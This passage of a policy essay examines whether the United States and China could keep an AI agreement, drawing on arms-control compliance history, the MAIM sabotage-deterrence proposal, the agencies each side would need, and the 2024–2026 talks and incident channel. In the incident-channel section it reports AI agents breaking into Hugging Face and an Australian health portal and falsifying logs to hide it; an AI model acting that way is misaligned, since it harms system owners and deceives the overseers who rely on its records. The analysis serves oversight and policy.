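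None of the causes that Chayes and Chayes emphasise fits this case. The ban was clear enough, and the Soviet Union was able to obey it and had plenty of time to do so. Some of the scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too, which nobody could disprove without inspections.

The case is also a warning about relying on whistleblowers. If 30,000 people worked on the programme for 16 years before the first major defection, that is one major defection in about 480,000 person-years. Most knew only a small part of the programme, and few could travel abroad. Even so, a capable government kept a very large secret for far longer than an AI project would need.

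### Nuclear treaties with inspections

Nuclear arms control has a better record. Baker examined treaties that stop countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, treaties that limit American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest inspection system in wide use has had no known major failure, and it detected the few serious violations states are known to have attempted.

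Weaker inspection systems did worse. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) used to concentrate on the nuclear sites that governments declared, and it repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to building a bomb despite inspections, governments gave the agency stronger powers. None of the secret programmes that the older system missed had produced a weapon by the time they ended or became known.

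This is encouraging, but it does not prove that inspections make states comply. Undiscovered violations would not appear in Baker's count, and states that plan to cheat are less likely to accept strict inspections. Downs and colleagues add that the deepest cuts came when the Soviet system was collapsing. The START treaty of 1991 cut long-range missiles and bombers by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent, when Moscow could no longer afford an arms race.

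Detecting a violation may also not end it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied the accusation and kept the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Between the world wars, American officials knew or suspected that Japan was breaking naval limits but, according to a history cited by Downs and colleagues, domestic politics discouraged them from responding. Two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the 33,000-ton limit.

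### China's record

China's record is mixed, and the most important parts of it are disputed:

| Commitment | What China has done | What is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, since 1997 | Declared former weapons plants and let inspectors into its chemical industry | Washington says it cannot certify compliance, because of Chinese research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses. China denies any violation. |
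| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, since 1992 | Allowed inspections at civilian sites from a list it drew up itself | Washington found that a Chinese company sold Pakistan parts for enriching uranium in the mid-1990s. It also objected to later reactor sales, which China said it had agreed before joining the export rules. |
| World Trade Organization (WTO), since 2001 | Usually changed its rules after losing a case, and ended export quotas on rare earths in 2015 | Critics say it often complies only on paper. After a ruling in 2012, foreign card companies waited about eight years to process payments in China's currency. |

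The Non-Proliferation Treaty demands less of China than it seems to. China may keep its nuclear weapons and, like the other nuclear powers the treaty recognises, choose which sites to open to inspection. Its compliance is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a limit on something it badly wanted. The WTO demanded more, and China tended to comply with specific rulings while protecting favoured industries for as long as it could. It was similarly slow to respond to the illegal production of CFC-11.

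This record does not support the claim by Dodge and Hochberg that Beijing simply intends to cheat, since China has changed policies it would rather have kept. But none of these agreements stopped the growth of an industry that China's leaders considered vital, as a cap on AI would.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, former National Security Council official Chris McGuire explained why the Biden administration did not try to manage AI jointly with China. He said Chinese officials see arms control as a tactic America used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. The host, Sebastian Mallaby, had a different impression from his recent visit to China, where he found academics and company leaders debating how to keep AI in line with human intentions. The two accounts are compatible, because people can worry about AI and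 still distrust an American treaty.

### American withdrawals

The United States has more often left agreements openly. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea. President Trump left the INF Treaty in 2019 over the Russian missile. He also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build the missiles the treaty banned.

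The Iran nuclear deal of 2015 is the most awkward case for American negotiators. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Wasil and colleagues report that Trump withdrew in 2018 because he thought the deal too weak and because it did not cover Iran's missiles or its role in regional conflicts. Iran initially continued to comply, according to IAEA reports, but reduced its compliance as American sanctions became harsher.

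Chayes and Chayes point out that a state does not break a treaty by using its withdrawal clause, but a Chinese planner would care more about whether the limit still applied than whether the withdrawal was legal. The Senate approved the ABM and INF treaties by large majorities, and presidents later withdrew from them without another vote. A US-China agreement on AI could end the same way after an American election.

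Democracies seem to keep some promises longer. A chapter in the collection *International Law and International Relations* studied alliances between 1816 and 1965. Alliances between democracies lasted a median of about 17 years, compared with about seven for alliances between other states. But alliances that combined democracies with other states, as a pact between Washington and Beijing would, also had a median of about seven years. Alliances are also an imperfect guide to arms agreements, because allies usually want each other to be strong and parties to an arms agreement do not.

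### Capacity, inspections or interest

The security cases can be compared directly:

| Agreement | Outside checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on germ weapons, Soviet Union | None | Large secret violation |
| INF and START cuts, both superpowers | On-site inspections | Both made the cuts |
| INF Treaty, Russia in the 2010s | Intelligence only, since inspections ended in 2001 | Secret violation, which the United States detected |
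| ABM Treaty, United States | Satellites | Open withdrawal |
| Iran deal, United States | Frequent inspections in Iran | Open withdrawal while Iran was complying |
| New START, Russia | On-site inspections until 2020 | Open suspension in 2023 over Western support for Ukraine |

Capacity explains very little about why these states broke or left their agreements, because all of them were able to do what they had promised. Inspections seem to affect how states escape a limit. States cheated in secret where checks were weak, but usually left or suspended the agreement openly where checks were strong. Their interests best explain when they did so. The United States accused the Soviet Union of serious violations of the ABM Treaty in the 1980s but stayed in, because a race in missile defences against a strong rival would have been costly. It left when Russia was too weak to mount such a race. The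 pattern is only suggestive, because there are few cases and germ weapons are easier to hide than missiles.

If the pattern holds for AI, the main danger under good inspections would be that a state withdraws openly. A state leaving the ABM Treaty still needed years to build its defences. A state leaving an AI agreement would already have the data centres and could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. A notice period would therefore protect the other side only if the departing state kept complying until the period ended, or if its chips could not easily be used for training. This is another reason to prefer limits on equipment to limits on conduct.

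The pattern also implies that a large lead would make it easier for either the United States or China to leave an agreement. An agreement would be most likely to last while each side still had something to fear from the other.

### If China no longer needs foreign chips

Cutting off a country's supply of chips would be an obvious way to punish it for breaking an AI agreement. The argument about self-sufficiency is that this threat will weaken as China learns to make its own. Suppose that a successful violation is worth G to a state, and that it suffers damage D if the other side catches it in time, with probability p. Cheating does not pay if:

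p × D > (1 − p) × G, so p > G ÷ (G + D)

If G is 10 and D is 30, a 25 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating. If China could replace most of the imports it lost, D might fall to 10, and the chance of detection would have to be 50 per cent. If D were only 2.5, the chance would have to be 80 per cent. A self-sufficient China would therefore need closer monitoring than one that depended on imports.

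McGuire expects the dependence to last for some time. He says Nvidia's best chip is about five times better than Huawei's and, based on Huawei's own plans, will be 17 times better in two years. He thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute to train a frontier model in a reasonable time, unless Washington sells it more. He also doubts that China would keep its side of a deal if it got ahead, and does not think any state would be confident that it would. The same doubt applies to the United States, which is ahead now.

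However, Washington cannot threaten to withhold chips that it already refuses to sell, and China has been ordering few of the H200s that it is allowed to buy. Mallaby also objects that the United States had to choose in 2022 between depriving China of chips and recruiting it to help keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. McGuire answers that the two governments could still cooperate where their interests coincide while competing fiercely. During the Cold War, for example, the United States quietly worked with Moscow on locks that prevent anyone from using a stolen nuclear weapon.

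Several things could offset China's growing independence. Washington could sell chips on condition that China kept to the agreement, which would give Beijing something to lose but would also increase the compute it could use if it cheated. Inspectors in Chinese chip factories could make cheating more likely to be detected as the value of foreign supplies fell. China would still depend on foreign markets and America on Chinese minerals, so each could hurt the other in ways unrelated to chips.

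China might be more willing to sign an agreement if it could make its own chips, because it would have less reason to fear that Washington would invent a violation as an excuse to cut off its supply. However, Washington would then have less reason to trust China.

### Sanctions against a great power

Sanctions have worked best on weaker countries. In the 1970s, the United States pressured South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on it for their defence, into ending projects that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Sanctions also helped bring Iran to the negotiations that produced the 2015 nuclear deal. But the United States and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and each could answer the other's trade restrictions with its own.

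Each state would therefore have to punish the other directly, even though this would hurt it too. Downs and colleagues think this can work. Between 1974 and 1994, the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half the cases it took to the GATT, the trade body that preceded the WTO, and some experts believe this helped to produce stronger rules. But governments have years to respond in a trade dispute. A tariff would do little to stop a training run that takes a month, though the prospect of a tariff might discourage a government from starting the run.

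The punishment also has to be believable. If the only response to a small violation were to end the agreement, the injured side might prefer to overlook it. The two governments could agree in advance on a series of lesser penalties that the injured side would be willing to impose, such as extra inspections, a temporary shutdown of the site and a pause in chip sales.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

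In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of enforcement. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, with measures ranging from spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to bombing data centres. Each country would expect this, so none would try. Hendrycks and colleagues think this deterrence already exists to some extent, because large data centres are vulnerable and no great power would calmly accept another's dominance.

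The proposal has an advantage over a treaty because it does not require either country to trust the other or give up its right to build. It could also support a treaty by giving each side a way to respond to violations. But it works only if governments can tell when to act. A nuclear strike is obvious, but a training run for superintelligence may look like any other large run until late in the process, and a breakthrough in training methods might not be visible at all. A government might therefore attack an ordinary commercial project or wait too long to act.

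The comparison with nuclear deterrence also fails on timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a country can retaliate after it has been attacked, but sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, which creates the pressure to strike early that Karl Mueller warns about. Bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war, and a cyberattack might delay the project by only a few weeks, after which the developer would repair the damage and improve its defences.

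Sabotage would also worsen the trade-off between openness and security. A government that expects attacks has a reason to bury its data centres, scatter its chips and conceal its progress, all of which would make an agreement harder to verify. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear rules for escalation, more openness about AI projects, and data centres far from cities. Washington and Beijing would have to work out much of this together, including which projects justify an attack and how each could show that its own projects do not. They would have to settle many of the same questions for a treaty.

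## Which agencies would run an agreement, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

Any agreement on AI would need officials in both capitals to run it. Asia Society's July 2026 analysis, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, divides their work into five functions: testing what models can do, judging the risks to national security, weighing the effects on industry, dealing with the other government, and making political decisions that everyone else has to follow. It concludes that no institution in either country combines all five.

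If the United States and China agreed not to release any model that could shut down a power grid, specialists would have to test each new model for that ability, and security officials would have to decide how much of that ability to allow. Economic officials would want to know whether the rule also blocked harmless products. Diplomats would have to answer the other side's questions, and someone would need the power to stop a very rich company from selling its model. The agreement could fail at any of these points, even if both presidents intended to keep it.

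Asia Society calls the main weakness an expertise-authority gap. In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models mostly lack the authority to act on the results, which belongs to agencies that mostly do not know how to test.

| Function | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); Energy Department for nuclear risks | Research institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory |
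| Security review | National Security Agency and other cyber agencies | Ministries of State Security and Public Security; the armed forces |
| Industrial policy | Commerce Department | Planning and industry ministries |
| Diplomacy | State Department; Treasury for the current talks | Foreign Ministry; Vice Premier He Lifeng for the current talks |
| Political decisions | The president | Xi Jinping and the party's top leaders |

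### The American agencies

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has more experts in testing frontier models than any other part of the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI voluntarily let it evaluate their models. CAISI can make recommendations, but it cannot license a model or delay its release. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations for the time being.

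The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and defends government networks, has far more influence and its own AI specialists. But their expertise is mostly in hacking, and an intelligence agency would be an odd choice for early talks with China. The Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cyber policy, has also tried to take the lead. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump has since replaced its director after a growing number of technology outages.

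The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Since April 2024, its staff have tested in a Top Secret setting whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Asia Society thinks nuclear, chemical and biological risks may be the easiest subject to start with, because neither Washington nor Beijing wants this knowledge to spread. Hacking is harder to discuss, since Washington accuses China of breaking into American infrastructure.

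The Treasury leads the talks with China because they grew out of Scott Bessent's trade negotiations. Bessent has influence with the president, but his staff is small and his department has little experience with AI.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 was a first attempt to connect these agencies. It sets up a secret test of models' hacking abilities, which the security agencies will run with CAISI. If a model scores high enough, it becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government up to 30 days' access before release. But companies can decline to take part, and the test covers only hacking, so it will not show whether a model could help design a pathogen or escape its developers' control.

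Washington can restrict a model quickly when it wants to, although Asia Society describes American powers over frontier models as almost non-existent. In one of Asia Society's own examples, the Commerce Department used export regulations to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that rivals could get round its safeguards. That power keeps technology away from foreigners, but it would not prevent an American company from training a dangerous model at home.

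### The Chinese agencies

The Cyberspace Administration of China has the most direct power over models, because it runs the filing system for public AI services. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above it, so the agency's warnings can reach top leaders quickly. But its main job is to control information. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, has gained influence over AI but is mostly concerned with data centres and industrial growth. The industry ministry sets technical standards and promotes the companies that a limit would restrain.

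The Foreign Ministry represents China in international talks on AI. It cannot direct any of these bodies, and it relies on outside experts, especially at Tsinghua University, to explain the technology. An American diplomat could therefore reach an understanding with the ministry without knowing whether the security services or the army would follow it.

China's closest equivalent to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading scientists and policy experts launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions whose main purpose is to represent China abroad. It does not test models itself, but several members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The quality of their tests is sometimes unclear. The Beijing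 Academy has been on the US Entity List since 2025, which would make it an awkward partner for American testers.

CnAISDA's leaders say they have the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the association's exact relationship with the government. The association uses a telephone number and address at Tsinghua. The government has worked through a network instead of choosing one institution to take charge of frontier AI, and it can still choose one later.

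The Chinese government has officially described the dangers of AI in its AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee published the second version in September 2025. It covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and it introduces a system for grading risks. American and Chinese specialists could use it as a starting point, although a list of risks does not include a way to measure them.

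### Why a capable state can lack this capacity

A government that is good at building large projects such as railways may still be unable to tell whether an AI model is dangerous. Testing for dangerous abilities takes specialists who work regularly with developers and see their newest models, and most people with those skills work for the developers. CAISI has built such relationships with American laboratories, but Asia Society found no sign that Chinese testers work as closely with Chinese laboratories. China's filing system gives officials practice mainly in checking content, not in testing for abilities such as hacking.

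High state capacity can make it harder to decide who is in charge of AI. China has strong organisations for growth, security, propaganda, diplomacy and the army, and each has a reasonable claim to AI because AI affects its work. Xi has also divided responsibility for AI among senior leaders instead of giving it to one. The United States has the same difficulty because its agencies compete for the president's attention and their leaders change with each administration.

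The two governments have moved faster on trade, where each already has the right ministry. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade to discuss tariffs and market access. According to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), the board formally began work in late September, and its agriculture group met for two days in Beijing in November. For generations, both countries have had officials who inspect food and set tariffs, but neither has an equally well-established office for dangerous AI models. Trade is also easier because both sides can gain from selling more, so the comparison does not prove that missing agencies are slowing the AI talks.

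### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. A technology director from the US National Security Council and the State Department's acting envoy for new technologies led the American side. The Foreign Ministry department responsible for North America led the Chinese side. Both governments published accounts of the meeting, but they reached no concrete agreement. The talks lapsed after Trump returned to office.

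On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House. In July 2026, Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It was easy to accept because neither leader had any reason to hand that decision to a machine. It also left open how far commanders could rely on AI to detect an attack or recommend a response, which matters because a person who has five minutes to approve a computer's advice is formally in control but may not have time to question it.

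### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. According to Asia Society, the Chinese government announced a new AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the visit, but Washington issued no matching statement. CSIS reported that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned technology. The two reports conflict unless Beijing announced the dialogue separately from its account of the meeting.

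Chinese and American commentators also disagreed about what the visit had achieved. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, said the visit had helped give AI a more practical place in the two countries' strategic talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. At that stage the two governments had agreed at most to hold talks, and had not settled who would conduct them.

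### Washington, September 2026

The agreement reached in Washington is better documented because both governments put it in writing. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry as saying the leaders agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". They also agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. The White House published similar terms on 25 September. It called the technology "super intelligence" and said the two sides had agreed to use this name, but the Chinese statement used only "AI".

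Neither side explained which incidents would count or what it would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails, according to The Straits Times (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

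Three days after the White House published the terms, a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry whether Beijing had adopted the narrower American approach, which concentrates on safety and early warning. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, reaffirmed the United Nations as the main place to govern AI and said China was willing to keep talking to Washington. The two positions are compatible as long as the dialogue is limited to exchanging information.

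Washington and Beijing both chose their trade negotiators to lead their AI talks. Asia Society had expected each government's choice of department to show how it saw the problem. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led a first round in September, and that officials were preparing the next round, set for 27 November, through the same channel as the trade talks. It is unclear whether that round took place. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman referred the reporter to the "competent department" without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

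Trade negotiators have direct access to both presidents and a long-running relationship with each other. But they don't control armed forces or testing laboratories, and they may be tempted to treat AI safety as something to exchange for concessions on tariffs or chips.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This is much broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks.

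The Chinese account is vaguer. It says the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep the technology under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account names no limits on military systems. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, or he may have made a general remark by Xi sound more definite than it was.

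Even as Bessent describes it, the agreement has large gaps. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation once or would have to confirm every strike. If one approval were enough, a person could authorise a week of attacks and let software choose all the targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that the two sides have not explained what makes an operation "major" or how anyone would monitor compliance. Outsiders could hardly check compliance, because a missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program chose its target. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its opponents. Each side would therefore have a military reason to make human approval as quick as possible.

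Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ reports that he gave no details about what they would cover or when the two sides would negotiate them. In Shenzhen that same week, he had told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Guardrails between two governments would not strictly contradict that position, but any that limited American companies would be hard to reconcile with it.

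The next chance to add details will be the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). The American hosts have cut down the official agenda, and *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that the hosts saw the summit largely as a setting for the two leaders to meet. AI will have to compete with trade for the leaders' time. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, less than four weeks after the summit, and the same officials handle both subjects.

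### What an incident channel needs at home

The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, and most of the work of running it would happen inside each country. Suppose an American company's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) accidentally break into a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell Washington. Officials there have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing, where someone has to understand the message and believe it.

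Similar incidents have already happened. VOA reported that in July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to conceal what they had done. Australia has since reported a break-in by an OpenAI agent at a government portal for health data. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that an agent getting into the other country's computers without permission would be a likely reason to use the channel. He said both governments would first have to require large AI companies to report serious incidents.

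California already has such a duty to report, but its usual deadline of 15 days is far too long for a hotline. Even a one-hour deadline would not help until the company knew what had happened. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says that the attack took place on 11–13 July and that the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been Chinese, Beijing could have spent a week investigating an American attack before anyone in Washington could explain it. A duty to report would therefore have to come with a duty to monitor agents closely.

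The two governments also need a common threshold for alerting each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that closes a hospital. The investor Stephen Wu asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Officials will get too many messages to read carefully if the threshold is too low, and will hear nothing until the damage is done if it is too high. The American order of June 2026 does not supply a threshold that both could use, because Washington intends to keep its test secret and is unlikely to share it with Beijing.

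The channel also needs staff who can read computer logs and explain them to political leaders at any hour. Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so ordinary office hours in the two capitals never overlap. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people working 40 hours a week. Either government can easily afford this, but the staff must know AI, hold security clearances and be able to wake a minister. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

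Even a prompt message may not be convincing, because a government that had attacked on purpose could also call it an accident. Let a be the probability that Beijing gives to an accident before it hears from Washington, and let d be the chance that Washington would claim an accident after a deliberate attack. If Washington always reports real accidents, then after receiving the message Beijing should think:

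probability of an accident = a ÷ (a + (1 − a) × d)

If Beijing initially sees a 50 per cent chance that the intrusion was an accident, and thinks Washington would always describe a deliberate intrusion as an accident, Washington's message doesn't change that estimate. If Beijing thinks Washington would lie only one time in five, the estimate rises to about 83 per cent. Washington could make its message more credible by sending it before China noticed the intrusion, or by providing logs for Chinese specialists to check. Those specialists would need to be skilled enough to detect falsified logs, like those in the Hugging Face case. Sharing logs could also reveal how American models work, and Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

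Beijing suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to restore it but have used it little since, according to UA.News' *美国和中国同意发展危机沟通机制*, which relays the South China Morning Post. Defence officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better ways of communicating in a crisis. An AI channel could fail in the same way if political leaders refused to answer it when relations were bad. Regular messages about small incidents would help, since the staff would get to know each other before a large one.

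### Whether political will would be enough

Asia Society accepts that distrust and competition remain fundamental obstacles, but suggests that weak agencies may be a more immediate one. It blames the end of the Geneva channel mainly on delegations of generalists who had neither technical knowledge nor authority over models. That explanation omits the change of president. Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI and might have dropped the talks regardless of who attended. But the American AI Safety Institute, renamed CAISI, survived the same transition, which suggests that an agency with useful skills is harder to abandon than a series of meetings.

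The opposing argument is that governments create agencies quickly once they want them. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, soon after its leaders became worried about frontier AI. Congress passed the law creating the Atomic Energy Commission less than a year after Hiroshima. Officials can also find new uses for existing powers, as the Commerce Department did with its order on Fable 5.

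These examples are better evidence about authority than about expertise. A president can quickly give CAISI the power to stop a release, although a court could later block that order. Training CAISI's staff would take longer. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited the Manhattan Project's laboratories and scientists, but frontier AI has been built by private companies. A new agency would therefore have to recruit experts from those companies or get their help. Political leaders can also waste the expertise they have, as the White House did when it removed Burns.

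How much the agencies matter depends on what the two governments promise. Declaring that humans should approve major military operations takes very little specialist help. An incident channel needs trained staff and reporting rules, which both governments could probably arrange within months if they made it a priority. A cap on training would need inspectors, testers and legal powers on a much larger scale, but neither government has proposed such a cap. If weak agencies had been the main obstacle so far, we would expect ambitious promises that officials failed to carry out. The promises have been modest, which suggests a lack of will, although leaders may also avoid promising what they know their officials cannot deliver.

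If the leaders changed their minds, perhaps after a serious accident, agencies would become the main constraint. Asia Society expects the current process to take at least one to two years to produce a working arrangement, probably a set of technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures. Barnett's estimates suggest that a fixed training limit might last only a few years, so governments that waited for a treaty before hiring the people to run it could spend much of that time recruiting. Washington and Beijing could both start hiring now without conceding anything, since each needs good testers to protect itself from its own companies' models.
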